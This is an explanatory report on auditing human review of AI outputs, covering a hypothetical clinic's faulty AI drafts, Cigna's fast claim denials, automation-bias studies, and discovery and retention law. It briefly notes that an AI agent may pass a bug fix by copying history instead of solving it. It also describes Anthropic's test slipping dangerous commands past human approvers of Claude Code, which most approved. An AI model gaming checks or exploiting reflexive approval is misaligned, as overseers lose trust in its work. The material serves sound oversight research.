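| Fault rate among accepted drafts | Faulty drafts that got through | Share of faults caught |
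|---|---|---|
| 0.55% (low end) | 10.6 | 40 of 50.6, or 79% |
| 2% (as found) | 38.8 | 40 of 78.8, or 51% |
| 5.04% (high end) | 97.8 | 40 of 137.8, or 29% |

The clinic's reviewers might be catching four faults in five, or fewer than one in three. The clinician has already read every rejected draft, so narrowing that range means reading more of the accepted ones. If the clinician read 800 and found 16 faulty, the estimated share of faults caught would still be about half, but the range would narrow to roughly 39% to 64%. At two minutes a draft, reading the extra 600 would take 20 hours. A quicker plan is to read every accepted draft that mentions a medicine and only a sample of the rest.

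The clinic also has to decide what counts as caught. The nurse corrected one fault in the message, the date, but missed the other, the tablet. If the clinician counts that draft as caught because somebody edited it, the message that harmed the patient improves the clinic's score. Counting each fault separately is safer. So is separating the serious faults from the rest, because the 40 that reviewers caught could mostly be wrong dates and names, while the 39 they missed could mostly be bad medical advice. There were signs of a similar pattern in the Stanford drafts.

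A month without complaints is no better evidence of real oversight than the rejection rate. Patients can come to no harm because the nurses were careful or because the AI happened to make few serious mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues make the same point about AI agents. An agent that fixes a bug may have understood the problem or copied the answer from the project's history, and the result looks the same.

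### 1.2 seconds a claim

Sometimes the pace of decisions is enough to show that oversight wasn't real. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx compared each test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis and flagged mismatches, and doctors then signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

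The average came from internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked. If they signed in batches, it is probably the total time divided by the number of claims, and nobody looked at any one claim for 1.2 seconds. An investigator without timing data can make a rougher check from the number of claims. According to the spreadsheets, one doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even someone who did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days would have had less than ten seconds for each, which is hardly enough to open a patient's file.

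Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete", and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) complained of "media misrepresentations". Cigna also published a list of facts about PxDx, saying that the software only matches codes and uses no algorithms or AI. Cigna said PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match.

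Cigna has said less about the 1.2-second figure. After publication, it sent ProPublica four examples of what it considered errors and omissions, none of which concerned the figure. In its formal answer to a lawsuit by patients, Cigna (2025) denied the paragraph of the complaint that contains the figure but did not give a different one.

Cigna's best argument is that a doctor has little to add if the matching rule is simple and correct. In that case, the doctor's signature isn't evidence of oversight, and an investigator should examine the rule instead. The rule was wrong for at least one patient. PxDx flagged a $350 vitamin D test, a Cigna doctor signed the denial, and a second doctor upheld it on appeal. An independent reviewer then found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so a low number of successful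 appeals would be weak evidence that few denials were wrong.

The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the patients' lawsuit continue. Some of their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The judge rejected the idea that an algorithm can make that decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly can't oversee the algorithm at all. At that stage a judge has to assume the patients' allegations are true, so this isn't a finding that they are. The case was still a long way from trial in August 2026, when both sides signed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) to make time for another deposition.

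In the same ruling, the judge treated missing records as evidence. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that there were no such letters for three of the patients. The patients offered no evidence to the contrary, so the judge concluded that PxDx had not handled their claims and dismissed the parts of their case that depended on its use. That reasoning is sound if the system does produce a letter every time, which an investigator with access to the system should test.

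### Approving 97% of requests

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. The figures may cover different users and commands, so the rise doesn't prove that people have become less careful.

The 97% is ambiguous in the same way as the clinic's 3%. Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, and a careful user would approve nearly all of those. Anthropic suspects that many users approve commands by reflex, and has some better evidence for this. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse. That comparison isn't conclusive either, since people may reject a plan as a matter of taste but have little reason to object to a command that lists files.

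Users' settings also affect the rate. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks, and these produce no refusals because Claude Code doesn't show permission prompts. Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have by default used an automated check instead of the user's decision. Many newer logs will therefore contain few human approvals.

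### How often people follow wrong advice

In an experiment, researchers know in advance which advice is wrong, so they can measure what the clinic could only estimate. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. Each person saw 16 listings with an AI's advice, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right for three quarters. Three car experts set the correct answers.

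| Share of all decisions | Advice was right | Advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant followed it | 54.2% | 15.3% |
| Participant overrode it | 20.8% | 9.7% |

The participants were right in about 64% of their decisions, and would have been right in 75% if they had accepted all of the AI's advice. They overrode the AI 30.5% of the time, but two thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and they still followed about 61% of the wrong advice. In an annual report, the override rate alone would look like vigorous oversight.

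Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. The extra detail made them more likely to follow the advice, whether or not it was right, and they overrode wrong advice 35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9% without it. Investigators should therefore be wary when an organisation cites a detailed screen as proof that its reviewers could spot errors.

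People can learn to distrust a bad adviser, but they need to find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had been consistently wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, and one that had been consistently right persuaded them 67% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%. The questions were deliberately hard, so participants had little chance of spotting the errors unaided.

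Most people who review AI drafts get no feedback on their decisions. The clinic's nurses learn that they accepted a faulty draft only if a patient complains or falls ill, which may be months later. An investigator should ask what feedback, if any, the nurses received on the drafts they had sent.

Professional experience gives only limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced radiologists' from 82.3% to 45.5%. The system was simulated, as the review notes,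 so the figures don't carry over directly to a working hospital. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, primary care doctors likewise sent some faulty drafts of messages to patients unedited.

Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made diagnoses less accurate than having no AI. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check. That finding is relevant to the nurse, who had to open a panel to see the current medication list.

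The nurse could also pass the draft to a doctor, in effect saying "I'm not sure". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly ended people's willingness to suspend judgement, even though the advice was usually wrong. Rewards for accuracy helped only partly. If the clinic's records show almost no referrals to doctors, the nurses may have had no doubts, or the fluent drafts may have removed doubts they should have had.

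### Planting errors on purpose

Airports have a more direct way to test whether people are paying attention. Software inserts a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener flags the bag, the software shows that it was a test, and if the screener lets it through, the software records a miss. The airport knows how many fake weapons there were, so it doesn't have to search thousands of ordinary bags to work out what share of them screeners caught.

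Anthropic ran a similar test on people who approve an agent's commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

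Anthropic published these figures to argue for its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so they may have cared less than people working on their own code. Tiredness may not explain the whole drop from 17% to 5%, because testers who click through requests quickly would also be more likely to reach 50. The test is still far more informative than the approval rate. Claude Code's users and the clinic's reviewers both refuse about 3% of what they see, but the testers caught about one in seven planted dangers and the clinic's reviewers caught about half of the real faults.

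The clinic could plant 50 errors a month among its 2,000 drafts. If reviewers caught 25, the range would be about 36% to 64%, much narrower than from reading 200 accepted drafts. But planted errors have several costs:

- A planted error could reach a patient. The software has to hold the message, restore the correct text and tell the reviewer, which delays the reply.
- Errors that are too silly measure very little. A nurse who deletes a sentence about squirrels, like those in Draft One, may still miss the wrong tablet.
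- Staff may feel that the clinic is trying to trick them, especially if managers use the results to rank them.
- Reviewers who know about the tests may take a real fault for a planted one and not bother to report it.
- Planted errors contaminate the records unless each carries a label that reviewers can't see but investigators can. Without it, an investigator might mistake a test for an earlier warning.

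The tests also have to start before anything goes wrong. If the clinic starts planting errors in June, after a patient has gone into hospital, it will measure how carefully nurses read once they are frightened. I expect most small clinics would do better to review a monthly sample of accepted drafts and plant only the few kinds of error that could kill someone.

### Misreading the records

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the error look more obvious than it was. Anyone who reads the nurse's draft after hearing that naproxen put the patient in hospital will look straight at the tablet line. One remedy is to mix the draft with others from the same morning and give the set to ten nurses from another clinic who haven't heard about the case, with the same screen and time limits. If eight of them catch the tablet line, the nurse probably had a lapse. If only two do, the clinic was relying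 on a check that rarely works. Ten people is a small sample. They will also read more carefully than usual because they know it is an exercise, so a low score is stronger evidence than a high one.

Hindsight also makes earlier warnings, such as the colleague's rejection on 12 May, look like something someone should have noticed. That rejection was one of about 60 rejections and substantive edits that month, a third of which concerned drafts with nothing wrong in them. Investigators can judge the missed warning more fairly by asking whether anyone had the job of reading those 60, and what that person would have made of "She stopped this on 6 May" without knowing about the nurse's message.

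A fast decision can still be careful. The nurse's draft had 12 words, which most people can read in about four seconds, so 11 seconds was enough to read it and correct the date. If other nurses take about as long over drafts of similar length, the clinic has to explain why it thought that pace was safe. A long review time can also be misleading. Mishra and colleagues made participants look at each listing for at least 20 seconds, but the participants still followed most of the wrong advice. In an ordinary log, a draft may have stayed open for three minutes only because the reviewer was interrupted by a phone call.

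A reviewer who makes many edits may be careful, or may just dislike the AI's style. An investigator should read a sample of the edits and count how many corrected a fact. If a reviewer changed the greeting in 200 drafts and a dose in none, the edits are poor evidence that the reviewer checked doses, unless all the doses were correct. Edits are even weaker evidence when reviewers have a target to meet, such as Draft One's optional minimum share of changed words.

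People also write reasons to protect themselves. A nurse who expects blame may type "reviewed, clinically appropriate" under every draft, and after an incident somebody may add a fuller explanation to an old record. When someone typed a reason is therefore as important as its wording. An investigator can search hundreds of records for the same phrase and check specific claims against the audit trail. The colleague's note is more believable than most because the colleague typed it before anyone knew of any harm.

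A defensive reason may still be true. The nurse may have read every draft and used the same stock phrase because the software required a reason. Before treating the phrase as a cover-up, the investigator should find out what the clinic told nurses to write there, and what happened to anyone who admitted not having time to check a draft.

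## When the records are demanded in a lawsuit

If the injured patient sues, the patient's lawyer will want most of the records that the investigator used. The lawyer will read the colleague's discarded draft, which the investigator used to work out when the medication list stopped updating, as proof that someone at the clinic knew about the fault two weeks before the harm. In the United States, the lawyer can demand the draft through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Some organisations would therefore prefer not to have such records, as Axon did with Draft One's drafts.

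### What a lawyer can ask for

Federal courts follow the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*. Most malpractice suits go to state courts, which have their own rules, though many states modelled theirs on the federal ones.

Rule 26 lets each side obtain information that is relevant to a claim or defence, is not privileged, and is proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, a court weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the information would help, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit. The information doesn't have to be admissible at trial. At the invented clinic, a judge might respond to four requests like this:

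| Request | Likely result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse's and the colleague's decision records | Hand over, with the other patient's name removed | They are short, central to the case, and only the clinic has them |
| Every draft that mentioned a medicine and used the list copied on 1 May | Probably hand over, with names removed | They show how long the fault lasted and who else caught it |
| The nurse's review times for May | Probably hand over | They show whether 11 seconds was normal |
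| Every draft since the clinic bought the software | Probably refuse, or offer a sample | Most concern other patients and other subjects |

Rule 34 covers electronic records in a party's "possession, custody, or control". The lawyer can specify the form, which matters because a printed draft may omit the times, the model version and the discarded text. Otherwise, the clinic can produce the records in the form it ordinarily keeps them in, or in another reasonably usable form. The rule also allows inspection and testing, so an expert could ask to open a draft on the clinic's system and check whether the medication list was behind a closed panel.

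The clinic may have to produce the drafts even if the AI company stores them, because courts often treat a party as controlling records it has a contractual right to obtain. Otherwise, the lawyer can send the company a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence.

Patients' lawyers already use discovery to get audit trails from hospitals. In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), a New York appeals court ordered a hospital to produce an audit trail because it could help show what care a patient had received after an operation. In *Gilbert v. Highland Hospital* (2016), another New York court ordered a hospital to produce one so that the other side could learn who had opened a patient's record and when. But a lawyer who asks only for the audit trail may miss a discarded AI draft, so the request should also name the drafting tool and its logs.

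### When deletion has to stop

An organisation must preserve relevant information once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, even if nobody has filed one. The committee that drafted the current federal rule on lost electronic data explained this duty in a note, reprinted in EDRM's *Rule 37*. The committee also warned judges against hindsight, because it may be hard to tell from early events what a later lawsuit will concern.

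The clinic's duty very probably began on 2 June, when the hospital phoned about the patient. It probably didn't begin earlier, on 12 May, when the colleague discarded the first faulty draft, because the patient in that case received correct advice and had nothing to sue over. The law of discovery therefore gives little protection to records of near misses. A clinic can usually delete such a record on schedule unless some other law requires it to be kept, so the record may be gone before the same fault hurts someone.

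A legal hold should be in writing and dated. In its hold, the clinic would tell the nurses, the IT staff and the AI company to keep every draft that used the 1 May medication list, along with any emails or messages about it. The hold should also list what the clinic has already deleted and when, so that nobody later mistakes an automatic deletion in May for an attempt to hide evidence in June. It needn't cover every draft the clinic has produced. The standard in the committee's note is reasonable steps in proportion to a party's resources, not perfection.

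### Negligence and intent

Rule 37(e) sets out what a federal court can do about lost electronic information. It applies only if the party had a duty to keep the information, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and can't restore or replace it. The court then has two possible responses:

- If the loss harms the other side's case, the court can order measures "no greater than necessary" to repair that harm. It might let the jury hear about the deletion, for example, or exclude a piece of evidence that the lost record could have contradicted.
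- If the party acted with intent to deprive the other side of the information, the court can presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the whole case against that party.

Even serious carelessness isn't enough for the second group. The committee reasoned that someone who destroys a document to keep it out of court probably thinks it would hurt their case, while a document lost through negligence might have helped either side. The colleague's record, for example, could help the clinic by showing that its staff read drafts and refused them. A federal court in Maryland applied the same standard in *Fowler v. Tenth Planet, Inc.*, stating that even gross negligence doesn't justify the severe penalties.

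The clinic's drafting tool, in the earlier example, deletes everything after 30 days.

| What happened to the draft | Likely result under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| The software deleted a draft of 1 May on 31 May, before the hospital phoned | No penalty, because the duty had not begun |
| The software deleted the colleague's draft on 11 June, because nobody thought to stop it | Measures to repair any harm to the patient's case |
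| The same, but the AI company still has a copy | No penalty for the loss, because the copy replaces the draft |
| The manager read the colleague's draft on 3 June and let the deletion run so that the patient couldn't use it | The severe penalties become available |

The second and fourth rows can look identical in the deletion log because the software deleted the draft on schedule in both cases. They differ in what the manager knew and wanted. A log of who opened the draft on 3 June could be the best evidence on that question, which is another reason to record access to decision records. A federal appeals court held in *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025) that a party need only show that intent was more likely than not.

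Courts can impose intermediate penalties for lost records. Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts* describes a case in which a party failed to preserve text messages. The court let both sides argue to the jury about what to infer from the missing messages and awarded the other side its legal costs, but didn't instruct the jury to assume the messages were unfavorable to the party that failed to keep them.

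State courts can be stricter. New York's highest court held in *Pegasus Aviation v. Varig Logistica* (2015) that a jury may draw an adverse inference from evidence lost through negligence, if the other side shows it was relevant. A New York clinic that forgot to stop the automatic deletion could therefore face a penalty that a federal judge couldn't impose.

#### A company that deletes rejected drafts

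Suppose a company keeps every AI draft its staff use and deletes the ones they reject after 30 days. The federal rule allows this until the company should expect a lawsuit, unless another law requires it to keep the drafts, as California's does for the first drafts of police reports. Judges take into account that the deletion was routine and in good faith. But once a lawsuit is foreseeable, the company may have to suspend the deletion. A company that faces such suits every month will find it hard to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the next one.

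The policy also destroys unusually informative drafts. At the clinic, the 3% of drafts that reviewers rejected or substantively edited contained about half of the estimated faults. A company that had kept only the accepted drafts could not show a court the errors its staff had caught, only those they had missed.

According to the committee's note, a court may consider a party's own retention rules, but breaking them doesn't prove that the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve records for a particular lawsuit. This should give some reassurance to any lawyers who worry that a written retention policy will be used against a client who breaks it. A clinic that promised to keep drafts for two years and lost some after 20 months would have to explain the loss, but wouldn't automatically face a penalty.

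### OpenAI's deleted conversations

The most prominent dispute over keeping AI outputs began when The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. Other publishers later joined the Times. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs to find out how often it had reproduced their articles, but OpenAI's systems were deleting some conversations, including ones that users had chosen to delete.

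In January 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had not assured her that it would. She then directed the company to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

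The district judge upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it reasonable to infer that some users would delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The inference is plausible but is little help in estimating how many did so, since people also delete conversations about their health, money and marriages. People don't delete rejected drafts at random either, so the records that remain can be misleading.

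The publishers and OpenAI later agreed to narrow the duty. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended the general duty to save new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to a list of websites that the publishers had named. The agreement did not change the duties under Rule 37(e). A hold that covers everything at first and narrows once the parties know what matters is a reasonable model for other cases, though for more than four months this one subjected millions of uninvolved people's conversations to longer storage.

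#### Handing over the conversations

In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), she found that it hadn't shown how this would endanger users' privacy, given that removal and a protective order limiting who could see the data. The district judge agreed in January 2026. In March, Wang told OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

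Attempts to remove personal details can remove too much. In a motion for penalties that July, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) said OpenAI had used an AI tool to make over 19 billion redactions in the 20 million conversations, about 950 in each. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. A clinic could make the same mistake by using software that removes drug names and dates along with patients' names. Someone should read a few redacted records before sending the rest.

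The publishers' more serious allegations are that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after they sued, lost some of the sample even after the May 2025 order, and falsely told the court that it couldn't search its logs for their articles. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected the allegations in August and accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case". OpenAI also said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery.

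The distinction between repairing harm and punishing intent affects what the publishers must prove to get the penalties they want. They ask the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. The committee's note allows a similar measure without proof of intent, which is to exclude one item of evidence to offset the loss of another. The publishers also want the court to find that the logs show "substantial and systematic" copying of their work. This is much closer to presuming that the lost data were unfavourable, which requires proof of intent under Rule 37(e).

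The News Plaintiffs try to avoid that obstacle by also relying on Rule 37(b), which covers disobeying a court's discovery orders and lets a judge treat disputed facts as established. A party under a preservation order therefore faces more risk if it deletes data. The plaintiffs also appeal to the court's general power to punish misconduct. That argument looks weak for the deleted logs, because the committee wrote Rule 37(e) to stop courts from using this power to set their own standards for lost data. It is stronger for the alleged false statements, which are a separate kind of misconduct.

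### Tesla's missing crash data

In 2019 a Tesla Model S with Autopilot driver assistance switched on hit a parked car in the Florida Keys. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, admitted he had been distracted, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. The judge sent the case to trial. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that she found McGee's admission didn't automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

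The case therefore depended on what a machine did and what a person expected of it, and the car had recorded relevant data. When a Tesla crashes, it normally sends the company a package of data called a snapshot. In an April order, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) describes how Tesla indexes each snapshot by an identifier for the car's Autopilot computer and another for the trip. The company should be able to find a crash's snapshot by searching for either identifier, but Tesla maintained that it couldn't find the one for this crash.

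The families' lawyers took a copy of the contents of the car's Autopilot computer to a hacker known as greentheonly. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025), quoting the Washington Post, reports that within minutes the hacker found key data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. According to Law360, a Tesla software manager testified at the trial that someone had probably deleted or moved the data by accident, but couldn't explain how.

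Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports that the jury held Tesla liable for $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict doesn't show how much the missing data contributed. The jurors also heard evidence about where Tesla allowed drivers to use Autopilot, which may have mattered more. But Tesla had to defend its account of the crash with a witness who couldn't explain what had happened to the company's records.

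Rule 37(e) would offer no remedy for the data from the car, because the lawyers recovered them. The rule's severe penalties are for information that is permanently lost. But an organisation whose data turn up late can still lose a jury's trust and have to pay for the search. The clinic can reduce that risk by having someone who didn't set up the system try to find one draft by patient, one by reviewer and one by date, including a discarded draft.

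### What privilege covers

Lawyers can keep privileged material out of discovery. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. A related rule protects work product, which is material that a party or its lawyer prepared because of an expected lawsuit. The other side can sometimes get work product if it has a substantial need and no reasonable alternative, but the court must protect the lawyer's opinions.

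Neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection normally covers a decision record. The colleague typed "Wrong. She stopped this on 6 May" to explain a clinical decision, not to get legal advice, and sending the note to a lawyer afterwards wouldn't make the original privileged. If the clinic's lawyer writes a memo on 5 June about how damaging the note is, the memo's privilege doesn't extend to the note. The lawyer's notes of an interview with the nurse may be work product, but the patient's lawyer can still question the nurse under oath about the same facts. When a party withholds a document, Rule 26 requires it to describe the document well enough for the other side to assess the claim.

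The answer can differ if the reviewer is a lawyer. If a law firm uses AI to draft an argument for a client's lawsuit, the drafts and the lawyer's edits would usually be work product, because they show the lawyer's thinking about the case.

Two rulings from February 2026 dealt with people's own conversations with chatbots. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York held that a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude about his defence weren't protected, because Claude is not a lawyer, its terms didn't promise confidentiality, and his lawyers hadn't told him to use it. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of a litigant who had no lawyer, treating the material as work product and the chatbot as a tool. Neither ruling concerned a reviewer's decisions at work, but a clinic manager who asked a public chatbot how bad a discarded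 draft looked for the clinic could easily create a second damaging document.

### Special protection for safety investigations

Some laws protect safety investigations so that people will speak freely and organisations will look for faults. These laws usually protect particular materials, but not the underlying facts.

| Protection | What it limits | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| 49 U.S.C. 1154, a US law on transport recordings | Discovery of cockpit voice recordings and unpublished parts of their transcripts; use of the NTSB's accident report in a suit for damages | Published parts of the transcript, flight data, the investigators' factual reports and witnesses' testimony |
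| Annex 13, the international standard for air accident investigations | Release of cockpit recordings, witness statements and similar material for other purposes | The published report, and anything national authorities decide to release |
| The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, a US law of 2005 | Reports that a clinic prepares for a patient safety organisation, and the analysis that follows | Medical records, other original records and the facts themselves |

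An exception in the American law on cockpit recordings lets a judge listen to a recording in private and allow its discovery if the published transcript isn't enough for a fair trial. The judge must then restrict the recording's use to that case. Annex 13, which the International Civil Aviation Organization maintains, similarly lets each country's authorities release protected material if they decide that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones.

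The law gives special protection in court only to voice and video recordings, so it covers pilots' conversations but not the measurements of what they did with the controls. By analogy, a recording of everything said in the nurses' office would have a stronger claim to protection than a decision record containing the draft, the edit and the times.

For American clinics, the 2005 law is the most relevant. A patient safety organisation is an outside body, listed with the federal government, that collects and analyses reports of errors. A clinic's report to one is called patient safety work product, and neither side in a civil lawsuit can normally obtain it. But the law expressly excludes original records from this protection. If the colleague's reason is stored in the drafting tool and the clinic sends a copy to a safety organisation, the original is still open to discovery even though the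 copy is protected.

A clinic can't protect a record by sending it through the safety system if another law requires the record. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), Florida's highest court held that reports of harm that hospitals had to make or keep under state law didn't qualify as patient safety work product. If a future law required clinics to log overrides of AI, the logs would probably be unprotected for the same reason.

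### Does recording rejections create liability?

The argument for keeping no record is partly right. The colleague's note would help the patient show that the clinic had a warning and nobody acted on it. Without the note, the clinic could present the nurse's message as the first sign of trouble.

An experiment with mock jurors gives this worry some support. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) had 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist being sued for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers varied what participants learned about an AI that had examined the same images. The table gives the approximate share who sided with the patient.

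| What the participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI flagged the problem and the radiologist didn't | 73% | 79% |
| The same, with the AI's rate of false alarms | 49% | 73% |

Support for the radiologist was 17 percentage points lower in the brain bleed case and 14 points lower in the cancer case when the record showed disagreement with an AI that turned out to be right than when no AI was used. Agreeing with an AI that was wrong made little difference. If doctors expect juries to react this way, they have a reason to follow the AI even when they doubt it, which would defeat the purpose of having a reviewer.

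The last row shows that when participants learned how often the AI raised false alarms, support for the patient in the brain bleed case fell by 24 points, to below the level with no AI. The drop in the cancer case was much smaller. A hospital can use the false alarm rate in its defence only if it has recorded enough of the AI's outputs and their outcomes to calculate it, so having a record of just one damaging rejection is riskier than having a complete set.

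The participants read a short description and answered alone. They didn't hear witnesses, argue with other jurors or learn why the radiologist disagreed with the AI. The study measured how knowing about an AI's finding affects jurors, not whether a written explanation of a rejection helps or hurts. The radiologist in the study also wrongly rejected a correct output, whereas the colleague at the clinic rightly rejected a wrong one, so the note makes the colleague look good and the clinic look bad.

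Deleting the note wouldn't solve the clinic's problem either. The colleague remembers the draft and could testify about it, perhaps less precisely and less favourably than the record. The patient's lawyer might ask why a clinic that relied on nurses to catch AI errors had no record of them catching any. Cigna could use the absence of denial letters in its defence because, by its account, its system produced a letter for every denial. An organisation that keeps no records can't use a missing record to show that something didn't happen.

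Missing records can hurt individual reviewers most, as with the police officers who use Draft One. If a clinic deletes its drafts to protect itself from patients, its nurses lose their best defence against the clinic. The nurse's decision record shows that the AI wrote the advice and that the clinic didn't let nurses change it, though the 11 seconds mean it doesn't clear the nurse completely.

Recording rejections creates liability for an organisation that never reads them. The cheapest way to reduce that liability is to give someone the job of reading the records. If the clinic had acted on the note on 12 May, the record would show a working safety system and there would probably be no lawsuit.

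### Three ways to handle the records

A clinic, or a legislature writing rules for clinics, could treat these records in three ways.

| Option | What the patient's lawyer gets | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | The decision records and the clinic's analysis of them | Staff write guarded reasons, and managers avoid analysing faults in writing |
| Protected safety copies | The decision records, but not the safety report or analysis | The clinic puts the revealing details only in the protected copy |
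| Protection for the reviewer only | Everything, for use against the clinic but not against the nurse | A careless reviewer faces fewer consequences |

Full disclosure is fairest to the patient in a single case. Over time, it could make the records less informative, because nurses who expect a court to read their comments are more likely to type stock phrases. The size of this effect is uncertain, and clinicians already write medical notes knowing that a court may read them.

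Protected safety copies are the closest to current American law. They work well if the original record stays complete. It would be incomplete if a drafting tool's "discard as unsafe" button sent the reason straight to the safety team without also storing it in the ordinary log. The patient would then get a record showing that the colleague had discarded a draft, but not that the colleague considered it unsafe. A sensible rule is to keep everything the software captures at the moment of decision, including the reason, in the original record, and to allow only what people write afterwards into the protected file.

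In principle, the best rule for this kind of work would protect the reviewer but not the organisation, because the clinic chose the software, set the permissions and decided how many drafts a nurse had to clear in half an hour. The patient would lose little, because employers usually have to pay for harm their employees negligently cause at work. But no general American law gives reviewers this protection. The 2005 patient safety law forbids employers to punish someone for making a report in good faith, which would cover a colleague who reported the draft but not the nurse who approved it. A clinic can promise to pay its staff's legal costs and not to discipline them over honest mistakes found in decision records, but its promise doesn't bind the patient or the board that licenses nurses.

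The clinic's best arrangement combines the last two options. The clinic would leave the original records open, send a copy of every serious rejection to a patient safety organisation, and promise its staff in writing that it will treat them fairly, except in cases of deliberate harm or tampering with the records. If the safety team found that the medication list had stopped updating on 1 May, its report would be protected, but the original records would still show the date the list was last copied. The clinic would also have to use that date immediately to find and warn other patients whose messages relied on the old list, regardless of how a lawyer might later interpret the warnings.

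## What to tell regulators and incident databases

The clinic can warn its own patients about the outdated medication list, but the same drafting tool may have the same fault at other clinics. Those clinics will probably learn of it only if someone reports it externally. Incident databases and regulators could pass the warning on, but their forms have little room for what a reviewer did with an AI output.

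### What the forms have room for

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near harms involving AI. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how the database's editors build each entry. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a common format for governments, designed by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), published by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, proposes mandatory reporting.

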